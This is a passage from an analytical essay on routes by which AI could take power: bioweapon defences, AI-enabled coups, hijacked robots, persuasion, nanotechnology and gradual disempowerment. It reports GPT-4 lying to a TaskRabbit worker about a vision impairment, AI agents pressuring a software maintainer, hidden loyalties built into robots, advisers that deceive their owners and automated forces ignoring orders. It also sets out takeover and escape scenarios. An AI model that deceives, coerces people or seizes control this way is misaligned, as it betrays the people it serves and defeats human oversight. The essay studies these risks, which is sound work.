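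He gives a rough calculation for airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system in the airways by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or less, at which point an outbreak stops growing.

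The individual factors are guesses, and someone designing a weapon would try to get around them. The weapon in AI 2027 spreads silently and kills only when a chemical spray sets it off. Buterin replies that sensors that sequence unfamiliar viruses could detect it before it reached everyone. He admits that a full biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous. His biological defences also don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, although he thinks these would be less likely to bring a sudden, complete victory. The defences only need to make an attack likely to fail in part, because an AI system that already held a powerful position would then have a lot to lose by attacking.

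He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. A superhuman bug-finder helps the attacker if only the attacker has one, but developers with the same tool could remove the bugs before releasing their software. People could guard against persuasion with a personal AI system that runs on their own devices and checks what others tell them. It would be slightly less intelligent than the persuader but loyal to its owner. At first, it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

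These defences have three preconditions, which Buterin states himself:

- Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- It must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

In AI 2027, the first and third have failed before the killing starts, because the AI systems have captured the political institutions and the media, and Consensus-1 has no rival. Consensus-1 would presumably also supply the sensors and filters, and could make sure they did not work. Buterin says that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and lamps in buildings. But in the scenario, the second-strongest AI, the Chinese system, makes a deal with the strongest.

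Buterin recognises that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He would prevent this by spreading AI and defensive technology widely, and he thinks that building a single dominant AI, even a well-intentioned one, could make people less safe. So his reply is strongest in a world where many capable AI systems actually serve different owners. His defences against disease are mainly relevant to question (a), because they protect people from being killed but not from being governed. For question (b), it matters more whether officials have independent advice and whether police forces and armies are under separate control.

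### AI in place of human supporters

AI might also come to power through people who want power for themselves. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to run the country afterwards, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI could do their work without having to be persuaded.

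A person or small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems sold to others, such as military robots that pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few officials might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and persuade the public until they were strong enough to take over.

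None of these methods requires robots to run the economy. Miners and electricians can keep working after a coup, as they can under an occupation, so the plotters need to replace only the people who could stop them by refusing to cooperate. That still takes a lot of automation if those people include soldiers. A government that used AI only to write reports would be much harder to capture than one that had already put AI in command of armed drones. The risk of a coup therefore makes the automation of armies and ministries a more urgent concern than the automation of mines.

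If an AI carried out a coup for human plotters and obeyed its orders, the result would be a human dictatorship, not an AI takeover. But a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the attempt would make it very easy for hostile AI systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the seizure and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. This seems right, since people who are hiding a coup from their own army cannot ask the army to watch the AI. The commenter added that if the AI seized a country and then handed it back to the plotters, that would be evidence that the AI did as it was told.

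For question (b), the coup argument doesn't require AI systems to find a place where the authorities cannot reach them, as Karnofsky's does, because a successful coup makes the plotters the authorities. The plotters could order the power stations to keep running and send the police after anyone who tried to shut the AI down. They would still need people to obey them, and how many is a separate and difficult question.

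### Robots that other people have built

An attacker could hijack existing robots instead of building new ones. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots, could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile power. Many robots may share the same software flaw, and an attacker who found it could send malicious instructions to all of them. If the robots were intelligent enough, they could carry out those instructions without anyone steering them.

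The damage would depend on the attacker. A lone criminal might use a drone to stalk someone, and an organised group might use hijacked machines for terrorism. The worst cases involve a hostile state or a rogue AI system. In the paper's most detailed example, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless vehicles block emergency services from using the roads, and driverless trains block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping.

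This would be a catastrophe, so it counts towards question (c), but it would not give the attacker control of the country. Driverless cars can block a road but cannot repair a substation or run a ministry. Once people knew what had happened, they would disconnect every robot they could reach. According to the paper, the attack would probably destroy trust in robots, and restoring it would take an enormous effort. An AI system relying on people to keep building robots for it would therefore ruin its own plan.

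Hijacked robots would be more useful as a threat. A government might hesitate to cut off an AI system that could set fire to its ports, and Karnofsky expects an AI headquarters to protect itself with this kind of threat. The threat becomes more serious as automation spreads. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people left to restore services after an attack. That would also make it harder for people to switch the robots off and manage without them.

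They worry most about a robot that does not exist yet, one with a human range of movement, skilful hands, an onboard computer and AI that can do any intellectual task. They say experts disagree about when such AI will arrive and that the market for humanoid robots is still young. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. To reduce the danger, they would design robots for particular jobs, set minimum security standards and ban the riskiest combinations of abilities. The ordinary robots in use now could help AI frighten people but could not replace the people it would need.

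### Can AI get people to act for it?

Almost every route to early power depends on AI getting people to do what it wants. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI system or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation that typically lasted fourteen minutes. Afterwards the participants rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

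The human persuaders had a good chance to win. Some had qualified through a tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching, in which they practised against the AI, studied their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place.

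| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

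AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that AI won by supplying more information rather than through a special power over people's minds. It might do less well in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at a glance, but the experiments tested only text. A personal AI adviser like the one Buterin proposes could help by checking claims as quickly as another AI produced them.

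Most of these results concern opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Getting people to donate is closer to recruiting allies, but Save the Children is a well-known charity that most people already think is a good cause. It is much harder to persuade an official to ignore evidence that an AI system is hostile, or an engineer to keep it running against orders. The scenario in AI 2027 doesn't require AI to do either at the start, and the study supports its modest claim that AI could be a very good lobbyist.

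AI systems can also pay people. In a 2023 safety test that OpenAI reported, GPT-4, with a researcher's help, got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. RentAHuman, a website that appeared in 2026, is meant to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Workers can do small jobs like these without knowing what they are for, and Karnofsky's AI systems would begin this way. Hiring people for such jobs is still a long way from holding power, because the AI cannot make them continue if they decide to stop.

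Pressure does not always work either. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to give in. One refusal would matter little to a system that could approach thousands of other people, most of whom might never hear of each other. But it would have to avoid being reported, and the more help it needed, the more people could expose it.

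## The case that new technology would replace the need for an industrial base

On the robots-first view, AI needs factories before it can take power, and in Karnofsky's scenario it builds them afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks AI could do without them. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he claimed that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest connection to the outside world could easily make itself independent of human infrastructure.

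His usual example is nanotechnology. An AI system would persuade or pay people to make a first generation of tiny machines without their knowing what they were working on, and these machines would build better ones. The later machines would run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. An AI system with them would not need mines, chip factories or humanoid robots, so the number of robots in the world would give almost no warning of a takeover.

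The idea is much older than the essay. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* traces the fear of runaway self-copying machines to *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. Many people who worry about AI do not rely on this idea, including Turchin, who thinks conventional robots would be enough. Yudkowsky offers nanotechnology as a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do, since it might think of something better.

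Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the idea at more length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They admit that a machine can be physically possible and still be beyond the first AI systems smarter than people, but their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could build it. The book's takeover scenario doesn't assume that AI can manufacture things atom by atom, and in *Resources for Part II* they add that the scenario is not a prediction.

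### Living cells as proof

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with biology because cells already do much of what the technology they have in mind would do. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Different instructions produce different proteins, so almost the same machine helps to build porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. Some proteins can also make other materials, such as the hard part of bone. Algae therefore show that tiny solar-powered factories can follow instructions and copy themselves.

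Engineers might also do better than cells. Evolution works through small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself, so it rarely produces a design that works only once every part is in place. In the giraffe, one nerve runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and goes back up to the throat. The route was direct in fish, and evolution never replaced it as necks grew longer. Cells also build mostly with proteins, which are held in their folded shape by forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron.

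Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) examined what machines could do if they placed atoms directly and used stronger materials. His designs include a computer made of sliding diamond rods, which he chose because it was easier to analyse than an electronic one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from his calculations that such machines could copy themselves and group together to build larger structures, such as power plants.

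Algae show that self-copying machines can exist, but not that anyone can design a new one, since algae evolved through billions of years of trial and error in which most trials failed. Algae also only make more algae. To outlive humanity, AI systems would need something that made electricity and computers, and no known organism makes a computer chip.

There is stronger evidence that AI could adapt living cells than that it could build Drexler's machines, though the machines would be far more useful to it. Cells already work, and biologists already alter them, but they are soft and slow and need the right surroundings. Nothing in nature works the way Drexler's machines would, so the case for them depends on calculation.

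Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as birds and fly more than ten times as fast. In his debate with Cotra, Lee used birds to make the opposite point, arguing that nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He suspects that the human body, which repairs itself, may be just as hard to imitate. Aircraft designers succeeded partly by leaving out most of what a bird does, such as healing and laying eggs, but an AI system could not replace industry without technology that reproduces.

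Human engineers have managed only small parts of the task. Physics Today's *Nanomachine capable of simple protein assembly* (2013) describes a machine, built by Dave Leigh of the University of Manchester and his colleagues, that joined amino acids into short chains, roughly as a ribosome does. The researchers had to load the sequence into it beforehand, and it was much less efficient than a ribosome. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* does not count other products called nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes and folded DNA, as atomically precise manufacturing, because nobody can program them to make large objects. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes research into diamond-like machines as largely inactive, although one commenter replied that two or three companies were still pursuing it.

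Slow progress by a few researchers is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that scientists have often seen what physics allows long before anyone could build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, about the size of the smallest visible speck of dust. The storage element in a modern memory card is nearly five times as wide and holds 1/57 as much. Feynman was right that storage could improve greatly, but one of the world's richest industries has worked on it for more than sixty years without reaching his figure.

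Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to move much faster because they see the remaining work on nanotechnology as mostly a matter of thinking. Their critics are more skeptical of that claim than of the physics behind nanotechnology.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Lee set out the objection in the comments on *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined a million AI systems designing a rocket, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person. They would finish the design much sooner than human engineers, but somebody would still have to build and test the rocket, and AI could do little to speed up those steps.

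A reader suggested simulating the launch instead. Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a rocket launch atom by atom, so every usable simulation must leave something out. The only way to find out whether the omissions are important is to compare the simulation with a physical test. The real rocket may also differ from the simulated one, for example because a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part.

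Another reply pointed out that engineers do not build several skyscrapers that collapse before they get one right. They have enough data from earlier projects to succeed the first time, even with a new design. AI could use the same data, and it could outmanoeuvre people even if it needed a few quick tests. This argument is good for skyscrapers, because engineers have more than a century of experience with steel and concrete, but it is less convincing for a self-copying machine unlike anything yet built, because there are no records of earlier attempts to learn from.

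In *Rethinking AI*, the writer Sarah Constantin makes a more general version of Lee's point. She argues that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, because papers, manuals and diagrams do not contain enough relevant information for AI to invent things that work on the first try. She does not believe that a language model trained only on existing digital data will invent molecular nanotechnology. She is also willing to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials unless researchers have tested it outside a living body and then in animals.

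Constantin is sceptical even though she now expects the AI industry to create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". She wrote the essay partly to withdraw her earlier doubts that modern machine-learning models were on track to acquire what makes human intelligence unique. She had also assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI, until investors put $675 million into one robot company, Figure AI. Her objection therefore applies to an AI system that has only read about the world, and much less to one that can order experiments, as Yudkowsky's would.

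Two of Yudkowsky's examples differ in whether the AI needed data from experiments. *AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It needed no experiments because a computer can simulate Go perfectly from its rules. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a fairer comparison for new technology. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve that problem, and that fewer of them ask now. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over about half a century. It supports Yudkowsky's case in that AI got more out of those experiments than many people expected, but it still depended on scientists having done them.

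### Fewer and faster trials

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding a horse to and from the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the riding to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip becomes only two and a half times as fast. In general, if a fraction p of a job can go s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

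1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

However large s becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 3 for the shopping trip. If thinking takes up two-thirds of a research project, a system that thinks infinitely fast would still need a third of the original time to finish it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a clever system would also spend less time in the shop. It could:

- find the answer in data that people have already collected;
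- replace a slow test with a faster one that is just as reliable;
- run many quick, less reliable tests at the same time;
- combine several tests in one and do the extra work of untangling the results;
- build equipment that runs experiments faster;
- design a device that works whichever of its best guesses is right, and skip the test.

They estimate elsewhere in the book that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, a one-week experiment would feel like about 190 years, plenty of time to plan the next one. People already plan more carefully when tests are expensive. Software engineers constantly try things and fix what breaks, while the builders of space probes spend years getting the design right and pack as many experiments as they can into each mission.

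The main historical example for this case is the Human Genome Project, which was meant to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. This shows that clever people can remove a bottleneck in the laboratory. But the project still took thirteen years, and reading a genome is easy to split among many machines, while work in which each experiment depends on the result of the last is harder to split.

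Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein. His theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, so a careful thinker could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse. But Einstein was looking for a law that fitted the observations. Someone who knows the laws of physics may still need many attempts to build a working machine, because each attempt can fail in a way nobody foresaw.

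The dispute predates the book. *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a review of an essay collection, discusses an argument that companies complain about the shortage of researchers but "do not complain that nature is just too slow". The reviewer replied that complaining about nature doesn't speed it up.

How quickly AI could develop such technology depends mostly on how many experiments have to happen one after another. If a self-copying machine took fifty week-long rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, the work would take almost a year even if AI planned every round instantly. If better thinking cut the fifty rounds to five, it would take just over a month. Nobody knows how many rounds such a machine would need. Cotra finds it hard to say that the chance of superintelligent systems becoming self-sufficient this way is very low, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly such systems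 could discover radically new technology.

### AI in the laboratory

Recent laboratory work offers some evidence of what current AI can do. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, described a set of AI agents called Robin that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the scientific literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and picked drugs to test. After analysing the results and proposing further experiments, it chose ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

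People did all the physical experiments. The project took about two and a half months from conception to submitting a paper, and it produced a drug candidate, ripasudil, that looked promising in cells in a dish. Finding out whether ripasudil helps patients will require clinical trials, which usually take years. Robin probably saved the researchers a lot of reading and analysis, but the project fits Constantin's view that new drugs will still have to go through the laboratory.

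Machines did most of the physical work in a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions and made the protein for about 40% less than the best earlier method. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

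The second project shows that running experiments in parallel can work very well, since 36,000 reactions took only six rounds. But GPT-5 still needed thousands of experiments to improve a process that people already understood, so the project does not show that intelligence makes experiments unnecessary. The task also suited automation unusually well because the reactions were cheap and there was a clear number to reduce. Inventing a new kind of self-copying machine would be much harder, although the argument concerns systems far more capable than GPT-5.

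An automated laboratory also depends on industry. It can replace the technician who moves samples between machines, but people elsewhere still supply its chemicals, spare parts and electricity. An AI system could use these supplies to develop its machines, as long as nobody stopped it before the machines could replace those suppliers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, according to The Spectator's account of their book.

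They would still disagree with the robots-first view about how many people the AI would need. A laboratory has far fewer staff than the world's mines and power stations, and its staff might think they were working on a medicine. The millions of people who kept the electricity on would have no reason to stop, because the project would look like ordinary research from outside. If it worked, their labour would stop being a safeguard once a series of experiments was finished, even if there were still very few robots. Lawfare's review of the book concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

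## The case that control passes through ordinary automation

The scenarios so far all involve an AI system that seeks power, or a person who uses one to get it. Another group of writers thinks people could lose control without either, through automation alone. Firms, governments and households would hand work to AI one task at a time, because it was cheaper or better than the person doing it. Each decision would make sense to whoever made it. After enough of them, people might still own the companies and vote in elections, but very little would depend on them.

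### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). His first scenario, "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that trial and error in machine learning works best when someone can quickly measure success. A campaign can try a thousand messages on Bob and keep whichever ones make him more likely to vote for Alice, but it can't find out the same way whether Alice would be good for him. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime.

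People would respond to each failure by choosing a better measure, and for a while this would work. But as AI got better at hitting targets, people would find it harder to tell whether it had done what they wanted. A system meant to make the public feel safe might hide police failures and discourage complaints. Investors would own shares in very profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would only convince them that they had succeeded. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a time.

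The AI systems in this scenario pursue something other than what their users want, though they are not plotting against anyone. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if each system followed its instructions.

### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets serve people partly because people make them do so, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions cannot work without people, though this is less visible. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because they do useful work. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of national output, and consumer spending is about 70%.

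States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, so an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology hostile to human life could outlast its human followers.

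AI could eventually supply institutions with the labour, tax revenue, soldiers and audiences that they now get from people. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, though they would not necessarily turn against them. Competition would continue, so a firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and a state that kept human officials might fall behind its rivals. People would also stop learning skills that they expected AI to take over, which would make employers rely on AI sooner.

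A healthy institution can restrain an unhealthy one, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both the law and public opinion. People can also become more dependent on an institution that makes up for another's failings, as happens when a state tries to replace lost wages.

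### From lost wages to an automated army

The sequence might begin in offices, where firms replace clerks, accountants and consultants with AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare payments. The government would have to tax companies and capital instead. Carvalho thinks it would need to "strike a deal" with the AI industry, which would gain a say in how the government spent the money.

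The state could become richer in the process. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30% and 40 is capital income taxed at 20%. The government collects 18 from wages and 8 from capital, so wages provide 69% of its revenue. Now suppose AI doubles national income to 200 while total wages fall to 20. At the same tax rates, the government collects 6 from wages and 36 from capital. Its revenue rises from 26 to 42, but the share that comes from wages falls to 14%.

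The government could use the extra money to give everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the state for money more than the state depended on them, instead of the other way around. Schools and hospitals used to pay for themselves in part, since educated, healthy workers paid more tax. A government might keep funding them because voters wanted it to, but it would lose much less revenue than before if it stopped.

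People without jobs cannot go on strike, but they would have more time to protest. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, sees this as part of the danger. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that governments can tolerate today's protests because most people have to go to work. If 30 or 40% of the population had time to block roads all day, he thinks the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. AI would also make protests easier to restrict. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and that the technology helped them suppress it.

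At the end of the sequence, the state automates its police and army, so fewer people could refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Duvenaud thinks a long and comfortable period could come first.

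The least certain step is the claim that a state that does not need its citizens will stop serving them. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which is not about AI, gives a formal model of why that might happen. In it, an elite shares just enough wealth to make revolt not worthwhile. Revolts never happen, but the threat of one keeps the payments up. If surveillance and automated police made revolt hopeless, the same reasoning implies that the payments would fall. Real elites might keep sharing wealth out of conviction or habit, which the model leaves out.

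### States that live on oil

Rentier states, such as oil exporters, already get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their worry that every industry could come to resemble oil extraction, with the owners of capital renting AI workers and needing no human ones.

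But states with resource income differ widely. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives the counterexample of Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s. The Gulf monarchies found oil under ruling families who are still in power. These families pay for their citizens' schools and hospitals but give them little say in government. These cases suggest that who controls the state when the money arrives matters at least as much as where the money comes from. If so, an established democracy might cope well with income from AI.

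But Norway is only a partial test, because it still taxes wages and its citizens still staff the hospitals and the army. No state has yet been able to do without people's taxes, labour and military service all at once.

Carvalho mentions that ancient Athens depended on the work of slaves, yet they did not get the vote. Dependence therefore cannot fully explain why some states treat their people well.

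Norway also owns its oil, whereas most countries would have to buy AI from companies abroad. Wossnig (2026) modelled both situations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. A country that owned the profits from AI mainly faced inequality at home, which progressive taxes and wealth taxes could reduce. A country that imported AI lost part of its tax base and gradually lost ownership of its capital to foreigners, whom a wealth tax on residents could not reach.

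### Would anyone stay in charge?

Carvalho thinks the power would go to a small human elite. He expects the US government to exempt AI companies from many rules so that they can compete with China, and then to draw them into its security services. The companies could buy up or put pressure on the firms that depended on them. They could also threaten to cut off a country's access to AI, and a cutoff would have the effect of a national strike.

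Cheap AI that anyone could run would reduce this risk, but in Carvalho's view the rich would still have less need for everyone else. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today, the government can tax the wages, profits and sales that the factory generates. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and cleaned its house, there would be no transactions to tax. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but disastrous. To prevent it, he recommends strict competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and national AI systems outside the United States.

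If such an elite kept control of its AI, a few people would rule, as after a coup, even if nobody had planned one. Tom Davidson thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment usually leads to this outcome. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, he argues that the gradual disempowerment paper does not explain how everyone could lose power if AI does what people want.

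His first point is that when wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are people. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. People would therefore still have most of the money to spend. Companies would have to compete for their business, and people could reject films, news or AI companions that made them miserable.

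Duvenaud replies that owners can lose control of an economy they no longer understand. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He admits this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of the argument. The aristocrats and kings lost out to people with ambitions of their own, which an AI system that faithfully served its owner would not have. Owners would lose out to AI only if it served them badly, like the advisers in Christiano's scenario, or acquired property of its own. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to AI owning property, since an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit.

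Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who lead the United States, China and the top AI companies would compete until they lost everything, because truthful AI could warn them and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

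But when he tried to make the best case for the other side, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are split among several rival blocs. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and those who insist on honest AI fall behind. With so many companies and governments involved, it is much harder to agree to stop. The more dispersed the AI industry is, therefore, the more likely it is that nobody keeps power, rather than a few people, though the difference might be small for someone who owns no shares and holds no office.

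### Voters and resistance

People might use their votes to prevent this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment partly by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud expects voters to back politicians who promise to protect jobs and human oversight, but to be disappointed each time because governments will fear falling behind their rivals. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies already do nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates.

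Workers who lose their jobs to machines may not vote for redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) tries to explain why many have supported right-wing populists instead by looking at what work gives people besides money. Their support for populists is evidence against expecting voters to demand a basic income, but it does not show that voters are powerless. People who value work for its own sake might well elect a government that banned AI from some jobs.

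In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios leave out resistance altogether. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and the belief that AI is about to take over could cause major social conflict long before AI could run a country. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". His criticism is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but the conflicts he expects could end well or badly.

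Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Once it had begun, people would understand it better and have AI to help them. But those who lost their influence early would have less power later. For this reason, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many of the participants whose agreement decides an issue are human. They also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people, which requires keeping staff who know how to make them.

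### Offices before robots

Much of the influence people would lose to automation comes from desk work, so they could lose a large share of it before robots were common.

| What people supply | How it gives them influence | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | Governments benefit from a healthy, skilled workforce | Software in offices; robots in manual jobs |
| Administration and legal work | Officials can question, delay or expose decisions | Software |
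| Policing and military service | Officers and soldiers can refuse orders | Surveillance software, then armed drones and robots |
| Repairs, transport and farming | Workers can stop the supply of electricity and food | Robots |

Carvalho thinks AI differs from earlier machines mainly in that it automates thinking. When machines took over heavy manual work, people could move to jobs that required more thought. He doubts there will be a higher level of work to move to this time. Some office workers might retrain as electricians or builders, but that would help only until robots could do those jobs too.

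Manual workers might do very well in the meantime. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before machines can do everything. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised countries, technology that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. Rising pay is therefore poor evidence that people are keeping their influence.

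Robots would remove people's last source of bargaining power, which is the threat to stop maintaining the machines. Workers would find that threat harder to use during ordinary automation than against an openly hostile AI system. There would be no attack to respond to, and the data centres they shut down might be funding their parents' pensions and running the local hospital. A government that wanted to reverse the automation might also no longer employ anyone who could run the tax system without AI.

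Gradual automation could also make a sudden takeover easier. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people get some way along this path and then lose control of AI more abruptly. Christiano imagined something similar at the end of *What failure looks like*, where military leaders give an order to their largely automated forces, which ignore it.

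## How many people AI systems depend on today

Workers can hold back an AI system by stopping work only if the system needs them, and the strength of this check depends on how many it needs. An AI that depended on tens of millions of workers would have to win over or coerce a whole society, as governments do. An AI that needed only a few thousand could hire, deceive or threaten them and ignore everyone else. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds.

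She guesses that AI systems depend on tens of millions of people today, and Lee did not dispute this. She does not know the real number, and would like someone to map the whole AI production chain and work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. Company reports and official statistics cover parts of that chain.

### Data centres

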